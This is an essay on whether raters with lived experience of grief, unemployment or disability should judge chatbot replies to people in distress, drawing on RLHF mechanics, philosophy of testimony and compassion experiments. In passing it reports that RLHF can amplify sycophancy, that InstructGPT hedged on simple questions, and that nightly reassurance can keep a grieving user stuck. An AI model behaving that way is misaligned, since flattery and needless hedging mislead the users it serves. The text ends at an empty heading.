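# Should raters with lived experience of a situation judge AI responses to it?

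## How raters shape AI responses, and what counts as lived experience

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on the judgments of human raters, who compare candidate replies and record which is better. Some of those replies go to users in distress. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of US adults use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for mental health support. A rater who judges a reply to a grieving, ill or newly unemployed person may have been through the same thing or may only be imagining it. Researchers say that people have lived experience of a situation if they are going through it or have done so in the past. Experiments can test whether these people judge such replies differently from other raters, but whether their judgments should count for more depends partly on who has the standing to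 say what a good reply is.

### From one choice to a changed model

A user might write that their partner died last month and that the evenings are the worst part. The model generates two replies, both of which contain condolences. Reply A also includes a question about what the evenings used to be like. Reply B includes a line about grief coming in waves and a list suggesting a support group, a sleep routine and a bereavement counsellor. A rater has to choose between them, though neither is wrong.

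If the rater picks A, that choice becomes a preference label. The label means only that A was better than the other reply on the screen, and both replies might be good or both bad (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Rating screens often ask how much better the preferred reply is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. A widow who finds the list in reply B unbearable and a student who mildly prefers A then produce identical labels.

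The developer collects many such labels and uses them to train a reward model, a second AI model that takes in a message and a reply and returns a single number, the reward score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two reward scores. If they are equal, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A is one point ahead, the chance is about 73%, and at two points it is about 88%. Only the gap between the scores matters. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted chances fit the recorded choices as well as they can. The model must also score replies that no rater has seen, so it can't rely on memorising pairs and instead learns to reward features that the chosen replies share. One choice between replies about a partner's death therefore slightly shifts the score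 of every reply that asks a question instead of offering a list.

In the last step, the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies with high reward scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. In the idealised version of this step, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), where r is the reply's reward score and λ is the strength of the penalty. If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, the odds of A against B rise 2.7-fold when λ is 1 and 7.4-fold when λ is 0.5. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved when this training makes a trait more common. Under light training, it does so if replies with the trait score higher on average than replies without it. The shift is small if the model already shows the trait almost always or almost never. They studied agreement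 with users' false beliefs, but the theorem covers any measurable trait of a reply, such as ending with a list of resources.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using labels from about 40 contractors. The finished model sometimes hedged on simple questions with fairly clear answers. The researchers suspected that this was because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Raters may then have rewarded hedging, and the reward model learned to favor it. The researchers did not test this. They also noted that the raters were not the users who had written the messages, so they had to guess what those users wanted, and that only one contractor labeled most comparisons. AI models now supply a growing share of such feedback, at less than a cent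 per judgment compared with a dollar or more for a person's, though Lambert concludes that they have not fully replaced human raters.

Collecting more labels reduces some rater errors but not others. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through the arithmetic for raters under stress. Individual quirks that point in different directions average out as labels accumulate, but a bias that raters share stays in the average however many raters there are. The paper offers a hypothesis and no measurements, but the logic holds for any shared bias. If people who have never lost a partner share a wrong idea of what the bereaved want to read, hiring more of them only makes the data reflect that idea more consistently. Later users of the data cannot easily find the problem, because preference datasets usually hold the message, the replies and the label, and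 only sometimes anything that identifies the rater.

### Experienced, professional and outside raters

An experienced rater has lived through the situation the reply is about, which in this case is the death of a partner. A professional rater, such as a bereavement counsellor or psychiatrist, is chosen for their relevant training. An outside rater has neither the experience nor the training. These labels depend on both the person and the topic, so a widower is an experienced rater for this message but may well be an outside rater for one about chemotherapy.

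A person can also have both lived and professional experience, and in mental health this is common. *The Social Drama of Mental Health Professionals* reports three figures: 53% of mental health professionals in a UK project had lived experience of mental health difficulties, 75% of 101 in a US survey had a history of mental illness, and more than 84% of 215 in a German study had been through a mental health crisis. These studies used different definitions, so they don't give a single rate, but the figures are high enough to make a simple contrast between "clinicians" and "people with lived experience" unreliable unless the clinicians have been asked about their own experience. Davis and Clibbens (2026), in *What Is the Value of Lived Experience Within Mental Health Professionals*, list several terms for people with both, including "prosumer" (professional and consumer) and Carl Jung's "wounded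 healer". Fréel, Hajj Assaf and colleagues (2026), who have both kinds of knowledge themselves, argue in *Multiple hats, one truth* that having both is an advantage but doesn't make a person's opinions more valid.

Screening can also put people with lived experience in the group meant to lack it. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, used a recruitment platform's filters to find 52 raters without direct experience of a topic such as migration or belonging to a religious minority. When asked, seven of the 52 reported direct personal experience. This error could be far more common with grief, since most people past middle age have lost somebody.

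### What varies within lived experience

*Unpacking the Impact and Experience of Working With Lived Experience Partners* defines lived experience broadly, as personal knowledge gained through first-hand involvement in events. This definition gives very little guidance on whom to recruit.

The most obvious difference among raters who share an experience is how recent it is. Some people with ongoing distress prefer the term "living experience", as *Exploring the value of lived experience in a mental health research centre* records, because their experience is not over. When the experience is a past event, how long ago it happened can vary widely within one sample. All 20 participants in *Afterglow* (2026), a study of AI memorials for pets, had lost an animal, seven of them within the past year, eight one to three years before, and five more than three years before. In the case of the dead partner,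 a rater bereaved a month ago knows what is bearable to read now, while one bereaved nine years ago knows what turned out to help. They might well choose different replies, and a study that grouped both as "bereaved" could not detect the difference.

*Embedding lived experience into mental health academic research organizations* counts experience of mild to severe conditions, though it generally expects at least one psychiatric diagnosis. It also counts family members, provided they do not displace the people who have the condition. For their review, Davis and Clibbens went further and accepted second-hand experience gained as a carer, a professional or an observer. Under that definition, a counsellor who has never lost anyone has lived experience of bereavement, which leaves no distinction between raters with lived experience and professional raters. When comparing raters, it is safer to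 separate people who have had the experience themselves from their relatives, and to exclude experience gained at work.

Findings about raters who have been through an event with a date, such as a death or a redundancy, may not apply to raters with a lasting condition, such as blindness or multiple sclerosis. A person living with a lasting condition changes over the years in ways that "before" and "after" do not capture.

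Fréel and colleagues also describe a stricter usage, in which a "person with lived experience" is a partner in research or policy who can turn the experience into usable knowledge. They hold that going through something does not by itself make anyone an expert, and that no two people go through the same condition in the same way. This may be the right standard for choosing advisory board members, but using it to sort raters for an experiment would define raters with lived experience as having the skill the experiment is supposed to look for.

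### Four ways in which groups of raters can differ

Suppose that 100 widowed raters and 100 outside raters score replies A and B from 1 to 5. The widowed raters give A an average of 3.5 and B 2.5, and the outside raters give 4.5 and 3.5. The widowed raters score each reply a point lower on average, but both groups prefer A by the same margin. If each rater's own scores are turned into a preference label, the reward model can come out the same from either group, because only the difference between a rater's two scores is used. The lower scores would matter to a developer deciding whether the chatbot is good enough to release, or to one who builds pairs by comparing one person's score for A with another's for B.

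But if the outside raters prefer the list of resources and the widowed raters prefer the question about the evenings, the two groups' labels will train the model in opposite directions.

Groups can also differ in how much their members disagree, even when their average scores are the same. Half the widowed raters might want the list badly and half might hate it, while the outside raters all find it fairly useful. Munir and colleagues found that disagreement could rise without a change in who the raters were. Raters who first had a short conversation with an AI interviewer about their own experience disagreed more about how harmful a set of social media posts was. The entropy of their scores, a measure of spread, was 2.05 bits per post, compared with 1.88 for raters who had not had the conversation. An even split over the five options would give 2.32.

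Finally, two groups can make the same choice for different reasons. A widowed rater may pick A because it treats the dead partner as a person, while an outside rater may pick it because it is shorter. Guidelines based on their reasons would differ, and the two raters may disagree on the next pair of replies. In the same experiment by Munir and colleagues, raters recruited for direct experience found the posts more relevant to their own lives than the other raters did (3.38 against 2.97 out of 5). The average harm scores alone would not have shown this, because they did not differ detectably between the two groups.

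### Reading agreement statistics

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which raters give the same item the same label. The simplest measure is a percentage. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed about 73% of the time, but two people choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means raters disagree more than they would by chance. By convention, 0.80 is good, and below 0.67 the data are a poor basis for conclusions. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, rather than from differences between raters or from error. An ICC below 0.40 is considered poor,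 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and anything higher excellent.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) report low agreement even among specialists. Three psychiatrists scored 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages on eight factors, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. On one factor, how well the reply made clear the limits of an AI, alpha was −0.203. The psychiatrists disagreed because they applied different standards, not because they were careless. One wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and gave 92% of replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply did not present itself as therapy and pointed to professional help, and gave scores between 3 and 5. Most of that disagreement is a difference in average score, which reflects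 their different reasons. Neither difference can be seen from the coefficient alone, so the interviews that followed the ratings are as useful as the numbers.

Low agreement does not necessarily mean the raters are bad. Munir and colleagues report alphas of 0.066 and 0.111, but they wrote their posts to divide people by background, and they treat only the comparison between conditions as meaningful. The ICC also falls when the items are similar, as two competent replies to a bereaved user may well be. A more useful measure of whether lived experience matters is whether widowed raters agree with one another more than they agree with outside raters. If they do not, experience is probably not what divides the raters.

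### The comparison that would answer the question

To test directly whether lived experience changes raters' choices, researchers could recruit people whose partner has died and people of similar age and background whose partner has not. They would show both groups the same AI replies to the same bereaved users, and ask each person to choose the better reply and explain why. They would also record how long ago the death was and put anyone with professional training in a separate group. A clear difference between the groups would not show which had chosen the better reply, so the researchers would also want to ask the user who wrote the message.

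Most studies only come close to testing whether raters with lived experience judge AI responses differently from other raters. Chi and colleagues had lay and clinically trained raters judge the same AI replies to people venting or asking for advice. By majority vote, the lay raters caught only 60% of the cases in which both clinically trained raters saw the reply endorse the user's own reading of events. But the groups differed by training, and either may have included people who had been in the user's position. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), 500 people from an online panel scored the empathy of replies to people seeking support, but the study compared human and AI writers and treated the raters as one pool. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) studied 20 users with a self-reported mental health diagnosis who had turned to AI for support, but it had no comparison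 group. Munir and colleagues come closest in design because they had experienced and other raters judge identical texts, but the texts were social media posts about immigration, religion and gender rather than replies to people in distress.

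## Arguments for and against giving experienced raters more say

Suppose researchers ran that comparison and found that widowed raters prefer the question about the evenings, while outside raters prefer the list of resources. A developer would still have to decide whose choices to train on. There are two arguments for choosing the widowed raters. The accuracy claim is that they judge better, because their choices come closer to what bereaved users want or benefit from. The entitlement claim is that they have a right to a say in how chatbots talk to the bereaved, whether or not they judge better. Evidence about how well they judge can confirm or refute the accuracy claim, but it can't refute the entitlement claim, just as tenants would keep their vote on a building's rules even if a survey showed they knew little about boilers.

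*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three models, two of which match these claims. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method that uses preference labels. On the evidence model, raters give developers reasons to believe something, such as that users will find a reply cold. On the authority model, raters give developers reasons to act that don't depend on first changing what the developers believe.

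The claim that experienced raters are more accurate also depends on having a standard of accuracy. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labeling, argues that lived experience is a form of expertise. It cites a study by Wallace and colleagues in which people with direct experience were more accurate than paid crowdworkers on specialized tasks. But the review also treats "ground truth" as something the labeling process produces, and if there is no right answer, no group of raters can be closer to it. Replies to people in distress could be judged by the user's own opinion of the reply or by how the user is doing some weeks later, and a rater who is accurate by one standard could be inaccurate by the other.

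### Knowledge that comes only from experience

The most direct argument that experienced raters judge more accurately is that some knowledge of a situation comes only from being in it, and that judging a reply to someone in that situation requires this knowledge.

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, uses the decision to have a child to defend the first premise. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and they could not have learned this any other way. It is personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. Paul borrows Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She learns something new when she first sees red.

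Paul concludes that a person cannot rationally decide whether to become a parent based on what parenthood will be like. Decision theory tells people to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the act with the highest total, but someone who has never been a parent doesn't know the values. Rules for deciding under ignorance don't help, because they still require the values, even though they don't require probabilities. Other parents' accounts don't help either, unless the listener has been through something very similar, just as being told that Vegemite tastes a bit like Marmite helps only a person who has tasted Marmite.

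Losing a partner plausibly belongs in the same class of experiences, so the first premise looks sound. The second is weaker because a rater is predicting which of two texts someone else will find better, rather than weighing up their own future. Paul accepts that people who haven't had an experience may guess its value about right, and objects only that they have no rational basis for the guess. But a reward model learns only from the label, so a correct label trains it equally well whether the rater guessed or knew. An outside rater who has read hundreds of accounts by widowed people might also know that many of them hate a certain phrase, even without knowing how it feels to hear it.

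Outside raters are most likely to lack a sense of how intense an experience feels. Paul writes that even if Mary could know that red would frighten her, she would not know how intense the fear would be. This gap matters less once developers have reduced each rater's choice to a win or a loss.

The argument can also apply to differences between experienced raters. A woman whose husband died after years of dementia has not had the same experience as a man whose wife died in a car crash. Paul's reasoning does not establish whether their experiences are similar enough for one to judge on the other's behalf, or whether an outside rater who has lost a parent has had an experience nearly as similar.

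### What a social position reveals

Standpoint theory supports the accuracy claim without relying on what an experience feels like. Táíwò gives a textbook version in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, in which knowledge depends on social position, marginalized people have some advantages in gaining some kinds of knowledge, and research should reflect both facts. For example, a person who has lived on disability benefits has had to learn how the claims office treats applicants, because their rent depended on it. They may see at once that a chatbot's advice to call the office is useless, while an outside rater, who has never needed to learn this, may miss it.

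In the 1988 essay *Situated Knowledges*, the feminist theorist Donna Haraway argued that everyone sees from a particular position. Haraway called pretending otherwise "the god trick" and thought that people with little power were the least likely to fall for it. By this argument, outside raters also have a partial view, so they aren't a neutral standard for judging others' bias. It fits disability and unemployment, where institutions hold power over people, more closely than grief, which affects every social class.

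Haraway also warned against romanticizing the view from below, and wrote that "there is no immediate vision from the standpoints of the subjugated". Standpoint theorists hold a related view, called the achievement thesis, that a social position only gives a person the opportunity to know something, and that they gain the knowledge through deliberate effort. Táíwò, who writes from personal experience of trauma, doubts that suffering usually teaches much and suspects that it destroys more often than it builds. In some psychology experiments, people who had come through a hardship judged those still struggling with it more harshly.

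Munir and colleagues' experiment on social media posts gives some support to the achievement thesis. Two coders read 240 explanations that 24 of the raters had written for their labels. Experienced raters drew on their own lives in 36.7% of explanations without an interview, and in 56.7% if they had first talked with the AI interviewer about their experience. Among raters recruited for not having the experience, the interview raised the share from 10.0% to 48.3%. These raters often drew on something other than the topic used to recruit them, such as class or where they grew up. The sample is small, but the results suggest that recruiting people for an experience does not ensure that they use it when they rate.

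### Discounted testimony

In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) starts from the premise that hearers have a duty to give a speaker as much credibility as the evidence warrants. When prejudice makes them give less, they wrong the speaker as someone who knows things. Fricker's main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where an all-white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man accused of rape, even though the defense has shown that the attacker led with his left fist and Robinson's left arm is disabled.

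The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes extends this argument to disability. *Precis of The Minority Body* summarizes her book's claim that physical disability does not by itself make a life better or worse. One objection is that disabled people who say they value being disabled have merely adapted their preferences to their circumstances. Barnes replies that this explanation is unjustified in most cases, and that the tendency to dismiss such testimony is a testimonial injustice.

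If Fricker and Barnes are right, a developer does a disabled rater an injustice by discarding their labels as oversensitive out of prejudice. But this argument supports giving the rater only as much credibility as the evidence warrants, so it is not a reason to count an experienced rater's label twice.

In practice, the discount may come from a quality check. Developers can treat agreement with other raters as a sign that a rater is careful, but Munir and colleagues note that this penalizes the differences some projects set out to collect. If a widowed rater sees something in a reply that nine outside raters miss, the check lowers that rater's score. This need not involve prejudice, and Fricker's 2007 account does not count innocent errors as testimonial injustice. In the later *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker describes the wrong as a form of direct or indirect discrimination.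 Indirect discrimination may fit a rule that disadvantages a group without singling it out.

### From one person's case to everyone's

People can deserve full credibility about their own lives and less about other people's. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, shows this by comparing disabled people's claims about their wellbeing. If a deaf woman says that she is happy and values being deaf, she is a far better judge of her life than a stranger who imagines it as a nightmare. If she has been deaf from birth and says that hearing would not have made her happier, she is comparing her life with one she has not experienced. Marsh finds testimony weakest when it concerns disabled people in general, partly because disabled people disagree with one another. Marsh quotes Eric Steinhart, who calls his own disabilities "natural evils", and cites a study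 in which 58% of people with locked-in syndrome did not want doctors to resuscitate them after a cardiac arrest.

Raters' judgments vary in the same way. "Reply B would have hurt me" is about the rater's own life. "Reply A would have helped me more" compares two replies the rater never received at the time. "A is better for bereaved users" is a claim about a group, and a reward model uses the label as this kind of claim, whatever the rater meant.

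An invented example shows the problem with generalizing from one case. Suppose 60% of bereaved users prefer response A and 40% prefer response B. A widowed rater who picks their own favorite will agree with a randomly chosen bereaved user 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), barely better than chance. An outside rater who knows what most bereaved people like, and always picks A, will agree 60% of the time. But a majority vote among 101 randomly chosen widowed raters would pick A about 98% of the time, even if nobody knew the majority view beforehand. The case for experienced raters is therefore much stronger when a large group judges each comparison than when a single rater does, as was mostly the case for InstructGPT. Marsh notes that data about a whole population can support claims that one person's experience cannot, though such claims then rest on the data rather than on anyone's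 lived experience.

Even a large majority can prefer a reply that does harm. Suppose the widower asks the chatbot every night whether he could have saved his wife, and every night it reassures him. Raters who remember the same guilt may choose the reassurance because it would have comforted them. If it keeps him asking, they have chosen the reply he wants even though it doesn't help him. The objection applies equally to outside raters who choose whichever reply feels right. Experienced raters who are looking back do have the advantage of knowing what happened next. A widow may remember resenting the suggestion of a support group that later got her through the winter. But she can't know how she would have fared without the group, so a developer would have to measure users' later wellbeing separately from their preferences.

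### The claim to take part

The entitlement claim is that people should have a part in decisions that shape their lives, an idea expressed by the disability rights slogan "Nothing about us without us". How chatbots answer bereaved people shapes their lives, so they should have a part in deciding it. This argument would not be affected if a study found that widowed raters were no better than students at predicting what bereaved users want.

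The argument leaves open who counts as "us". People have a stake in replies about bereavement because they may receive them, so someone whose partner is dying has as much of a stake as someone widowed nine years ago, and almost anyone may need such a reply one day. Experienced raters have a stronger claim to a distinct say on a lifelong condition such as blindness from birth, because the people affected and the people with experience are nearly the same group.

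The case for involving people with lived experience does not settle how they should take part. A rater who chooses between two replies cannot object that both are bad, or that a chatbot should not be handling the conversation. Joining the group that writes the rating guidelines might give a person more influence than submitting thousands of ratings.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* proposes two conditions for raters to have real authority. They must be a random or representative sample of the general population, and developers probably have to agree to be bound by their judgment. A pool of only widowed people fails the first condition, unless the relevant public is the people who will receive these replies. The paper also considers the objection that raters cannot have independent authority over developers, because the developers set up the task and the raters answer to them. This objection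 is serious for paid raters, who may lose work if a client rejects their answers.

### Who gets recruited, and what they are asked to represent

Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but criticizes a common way of applying it, which is to defer to whoever in the room belongs to the affected group. The essay opens with a journalist, Helen, who offers Táíwò a story because she has no idea what it is like to be Black. Táíwò is Black but also a professor, and did not grow up in the kind of poor, segregated neighborhood she was imagining. Someone who did would probably never have been on the phone with her. People who reach positions of influence often get there because of ways they differ from the group they then seem to represent. Táíwò calls the result elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources.

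Rater pools are selected too. Munir and colleagues recruited people who lived in the US or Canada, spoke fluent English and had an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks. A similar filter for widowed raters would miss most people who are in hospital, offline or too distressed to work. Táíwò's argument is therefore a reason not to treat such a pool as representative of bereaved people. But it isn't a reason to prefer raters who haven't been widowed, because they come through the same filter, and Táíwò concedes that the person deferred to may well know more than the others in the room.

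As an alternative, Táíwò describes the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. A month after the city changed its water source in 2014, residents reported that the water was discolored and had an alarming smell. The state's environmental agency insisted that the water was safe. Residents worked with scientists, gave neighbors sampling kits and exposed the agency's lead report as fraudulent. They could tell from experience that something was wrong, and laboratory tests proved it. Experienced raters could similarly flag replies that seem harmful, and researchers could then test those replies with users.

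Recruiting people for their experience can also burden them unfairly. Davis (2016), in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, describes a Black woman, the only person of color in a seminar, whose professor asks about her experience during a discussion of an article about Black men. Davis calls this compulsory representation, in which others include a person only so that she can supply what they take to be her group's distinctive view. It makes the group look uniform, and the pressure may leave her less able to say what she does know. Fricker had argued that too much credibility is usually an advantage and wrongs a person only when it accumulates over a long time. Davis replies that it can wrong a person directly, because anyone else of the same type would have served equally well. Asking a widow to rate responses by what bereaved people want comes close to this. Asking what she herself would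 have wanted avoids the problem and keeps to the kind of testimony that Marsh finds strongest.

### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

The wording of the question also determines what kind of data a project collects. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation collects raters' own views, much as a survey does. Prescriptive annotation asks all raters to apply one view, set out in the project's written guidelines.

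In an experiment on how instructions affect agreement, 60 people in three groups of 20 labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful. They agreed 73.9% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.20. The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, and agreed 72.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15. Without detailed guidelines, people asked to apply a rule seem to have relied on their own opinions.

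Whether experienced raters should have more say depends on the developer's aim. A developer who wants to describe how bereaved people react to replies A and B should survey widowed raters, because outside raters can only predict their answers. If the aim is to describe the views of the general public, the pool should include widowed people in proportion to their numbers, and giving them extra weight would distort the result. Either survey needs many raters per item, dozens if not hundreds according to Röttger and colleagues, who cite a study that collected labels from 641 people but for only 15 texts.

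A developer with a prescriptive aim might set the rule that a reply must acknowledge the loss before it offers resources. The best rater is then whoever applies the rule most reliably, and being widowed gives a person no particular advantage in that. Who wrote the rule matters more. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines may disregard minority views if marginalized people don't help write them. They also recommend raters with varied experiences even for prescriptive work, because no guidelines cover every case. If a project never chooses between the two aims, as can easily happen when it asks raters which reply is "better" with little further guidance, its labels neither record a range of views nor reflect one consistently.

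Perspectivism takes the descriptive aim further by holding that, on subjective tasks, differing labels can be legitimate readings from different social positions, and that a model should learn the range of readings rather than a single consensus. Munir and colleagues therefore count the lower agreement after their interviews as a success, though they say it would be a failure under a prescriptive aim. Perspectivism is a good reason to include experienced raters and to keep their labels separate from everyone else's. But it fits poorly with the claim that experienced raters judge more accurately, because if the widowed and outside readings are both legitimate, neither is more accurate. The developer still has to choose between them, since the chatbot can send the widower only one reply. A developer who favors the widowed raters needs another reason, such as their entitlement to a say or their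 similarity to the users who will receive the replies.

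## Experiments on whether having been through it makes people more compassionate

Developers who recruit widowed raters may expect them to favor gentler replies because they have suffered a similar loss. Psychologists have tested versions of the theory that people feel more compassion for hardships they have been through since at least the 1980s. It holds up fairly well when the other person is simply in pain, but much less well when that person is failing to cope. The experiments differ considerably from AI training. Most participants read a short story about a stranger and reported how much compassion they felt, but a rater who feels little compassion for a user can still pick the kinder reply.

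### Sympathy for someone going through the same thing

*Do Histories of Painful Life Experiences Affect the Expression of Empathy* (Yaghoubi Jami, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1980s experiment in which Barnett and colleagues had people listen to a rape victim talking with her therapist. Listeners who had suffered abuse themselves felt more empathy for her. Christy and Voigt reported in 1994 that when people were asked whether they would step in if they saw someone abusing a child, those with a history of childhood abuse were more likely than others to say they would.

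*I've Been there, Too* (Batson, Sympson and colleagues, 1996) found that the effect of similar experience on empathy depended on sex. In the first study, participants watched a person of their own sex receive mild but uncomfortable electric shocks. Women who had prepared to receive the shocks themselves felt more empathy than women who had not, while men who had prepared felt less. In the second, participants read a transcript in which a teenager of their own sex described an upsetting experience. Women who had gone through something similar at that age felt more empathy than other women, but men showed no difference. *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren, 2015) cites this work as finding that participants who had had acne felt more compassion for a teenager with acne, but omits that the effect appeared only in women.

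Two small laboratory studies of bereavement found no evidence that it made people more concerned for others. Yaghoubi Jami and colleagues showed 33 students pictures of strangers in pain, such as a man standing in a graveyard. The 18 who had lost someone close and still felt sad about it reported being better able to imagine the strangers' grief than the other students did, but they did not report more concern. In *Empathic concern and personal distress depend on situational but not dispositional factors*, 45 participants who had lost a close relative were less upset by other people's pain than participants who had not (2.49 against 3.08). Their concern for the person in pain was also slightly lower (3.19 against 3.59), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

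The evidence is more favorable for hardship in general. In the literature review *Epidemiology of compassion*, nine of 13 tests linked past adversity or stressful events to greater compassion. In one of the studies it covers, *Suffering and Compassion*, Lim and DeSteno (2015) asked 224 Americans about illness, violence, bereavement, disasters and other hardships. People who had faced more severe hardships described themselves as more compassionate (a standardized coefficient of 0.36, a moderate link). How recently the hardships had happened did not predict compassion, which counts against the idea that compassion fades with time. But Lim and DeSteno measured a general disposition, with statements such as "It's important to take care of people who are vulnerable." Someone can agree with that and still be impatient with a stranger who is handling a familiar problem badly.

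### Harsher judgments of people who give up

Ruttan and colleagues accepted that shared experience often increases sympathy, but suspected that it reduces it when the other person gives up or breaks down. They ran five studies to test this.

The first experiment took place in March at a polar plunge, an event where people enter icy water. The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to answer questions either in the heated waiting room before their plunge or within a week after it. Everyone read about Pat, who was determined to take the plunge but found the cold unbearable while waiting and went home. On a scale from 1 to 7, compassion for Pat averaged 4.60 among people who hadn't yet plunged and 3.54 among those who had. Contempt averaged 1.90 before the plunge and 2.98 after it. The people in the waiting room are an imperfect stand-in for outside raters, because they were about to face the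 cold themselves and their nerves may have made them unusually forgiving.

People who had done the plunge may also have been harsher because they knew it was easier than it looks. The second study therefore used an invented test that none of its 135 student participants could have taken before. They spent 20 minutes memorizing nine-digit numbers, a task the researchers said employers used to assess staff. The students judged an employee who had become too tired to finish the same test. They were randomly assigned to do this while still taking the test, a week after completing it, or without taking it at all. On a scale from 0 to 100, the students who had finished a week earlier rated the employee's competence at 41.9, those who had never taken the test at 47.4, and those in the middle of it at 54.3. Willingness to rehire the employee followed the same order.

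The students still taking the test had worked on the same task as those who had finished. If knowing what the test was like made people strict, both groups should have been strict, but those still taking it were the most lenient. However, they didn't yet know that they would get to the end, and Ruttan and colleagues treat that knowledge as part of their explanation.

### Judging a man who cannot find work

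The third study is the main evidence on unemployment. The researchers recruited 227 Americans online and sorted them into three groups: people who had lost a job involuntarily and were looking for work, employed people who had once been unemployed and looking for work, and employed people who had never had a gap between jobs. All of them read about a man who had applied for many jobs without success. Worn down by the rejections, he accepted a friend's offer to help sell small quantities of illegal drugs and stopped looking for legal work. Participants rated their compassion for him, their overall opinion of him, and how hard it is to overcome being unemployed, all on scales from 1 to 7.

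| Participants | Compassion | Overall opinion | Difficulty of overcoming unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formerly unemployed | 4.36 | 3.87 | 4.60 |
| Never unemployed | 4.78 | 4.22 | 5.01 |
| Currently unemployed | 5.15 | 4.56 | 5.48 |

The formerly unemployed were the harshest group on all three measures. Ruttan and colleagues compared them with the other two groups combined and found a clear difference in compassion (p = 0.002). But a developer choosing between experienced and outside raters needs to know how the formerly unemployed compare with the never unemployed alone, and the evidence for that difference is weaker. The published statistics imply groups of about 84 formerly, 76 currently and 67 never unemployed people. At those sizes, the 0.42-point gap in compassion between the formerly and the never unemployed has a p-value of about 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.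 The gap between the same two groups in the memory test also misses that threshold. The compassion gap means that a randomly chosen person who had never been unemployed would report more compassion than a randomly chosen formerly unemployed person about 58% of the time.

The evidence for a difference between current and former experience is much stronger. The two groups were 0.79 points apart (p < 0.001). A researcher who had combined them as "people with lived experience of unemployment" would have found an average of about 4.74, almost the same as the 4.78 average for people without it, and might have concluded that experience made no difference.

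The study can't show that getting through unemployment made anyone harsher, because researchers can't assign people to lose their jobs. People who find work again may have been more confident or more employable from the start, while those who struggle longest are still in the unemployed group at the time of the study. Ruttan and colleagues found that politics, education and social class didn't predict compassion. Among the currently unemployed, those who had been out of work longer tended to feel more compassion, though that result was borderline.

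Because the man in the study dealt drugs, we can conclude less from it about ordinary job loss. Participants who disapproved of him may have been reacting to his crime, or to his giving up the job search, rather than to his distress. A user who tells a chatbot that they were laid off and have stopped sleeping has done nothing wrong, and the study does not show that formerly unemployed people would judge them harshly.

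### When the person copes

The fourth study tested whether the harshness depends on the person failing to endure the hardship. The researchers asked 323 people whether they had ever been bullied or teased, then had each read one of three stories about a high school student. In the first, bullies torment the student until he attacks them and other students nearby, leaving several in need of medical care. In the second, he endures the same bullying. In the third, he commits the same violence out of grief over a sibling's death.

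Participants who had been bullied felt less compassion than others for the student who lashed out at his bullies (4.89 against 5.43). They felt more compassion for the student who endured the bullying (5.98 against 5.68), though this difference could be chance (p = 0.099). Their overall opinion of him was more clearly favorable (5.51 against 5.12, p = 0.027). In the grief story, the two groups did not differ reliably. These results suggest that having been bullied made people harsher only toward someone who failed to cope with bullying, rather than less tolerant of violence or weakness in general.

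That result makes the third study easier to reconcile with the research on sympathy. The people in Barnett's and Batson's experiments were suffering, but nothing suggests they had let anyone down. A bereaved user who writes that the evenings are hard is more like them than like the student who attacks bystanders. Users such as a widower who has stopped opening his mail and missed his daughter's birthday are harder to place. He is failing to cope, but he has broken no law and hurt nobody physically. In Ruttan and colleagues' two studies of serious hardship, the person being judged both failed to cope and did harm, while their two studies without harm involved a cold swim and a memory test. None of the four studies shows how people who have come through a serious hardship judge someone who is only failing to cope.

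In the last study, 112 people read the story of the violent student and said which of two teachers he should approach for a lighter punishment. One teacher had overcome bullying as a teenager, and the other had no experience of it. Ninety-nine people chose the teacher who had overcome bullying, including 42 of the 45 who had been bullied themselves. Developers who expect experienced raters to be more lenient would be relying on the same intuition, and even those raters might not notice that it was wrong in their case.

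### Why an ordeal can look easier afterwards

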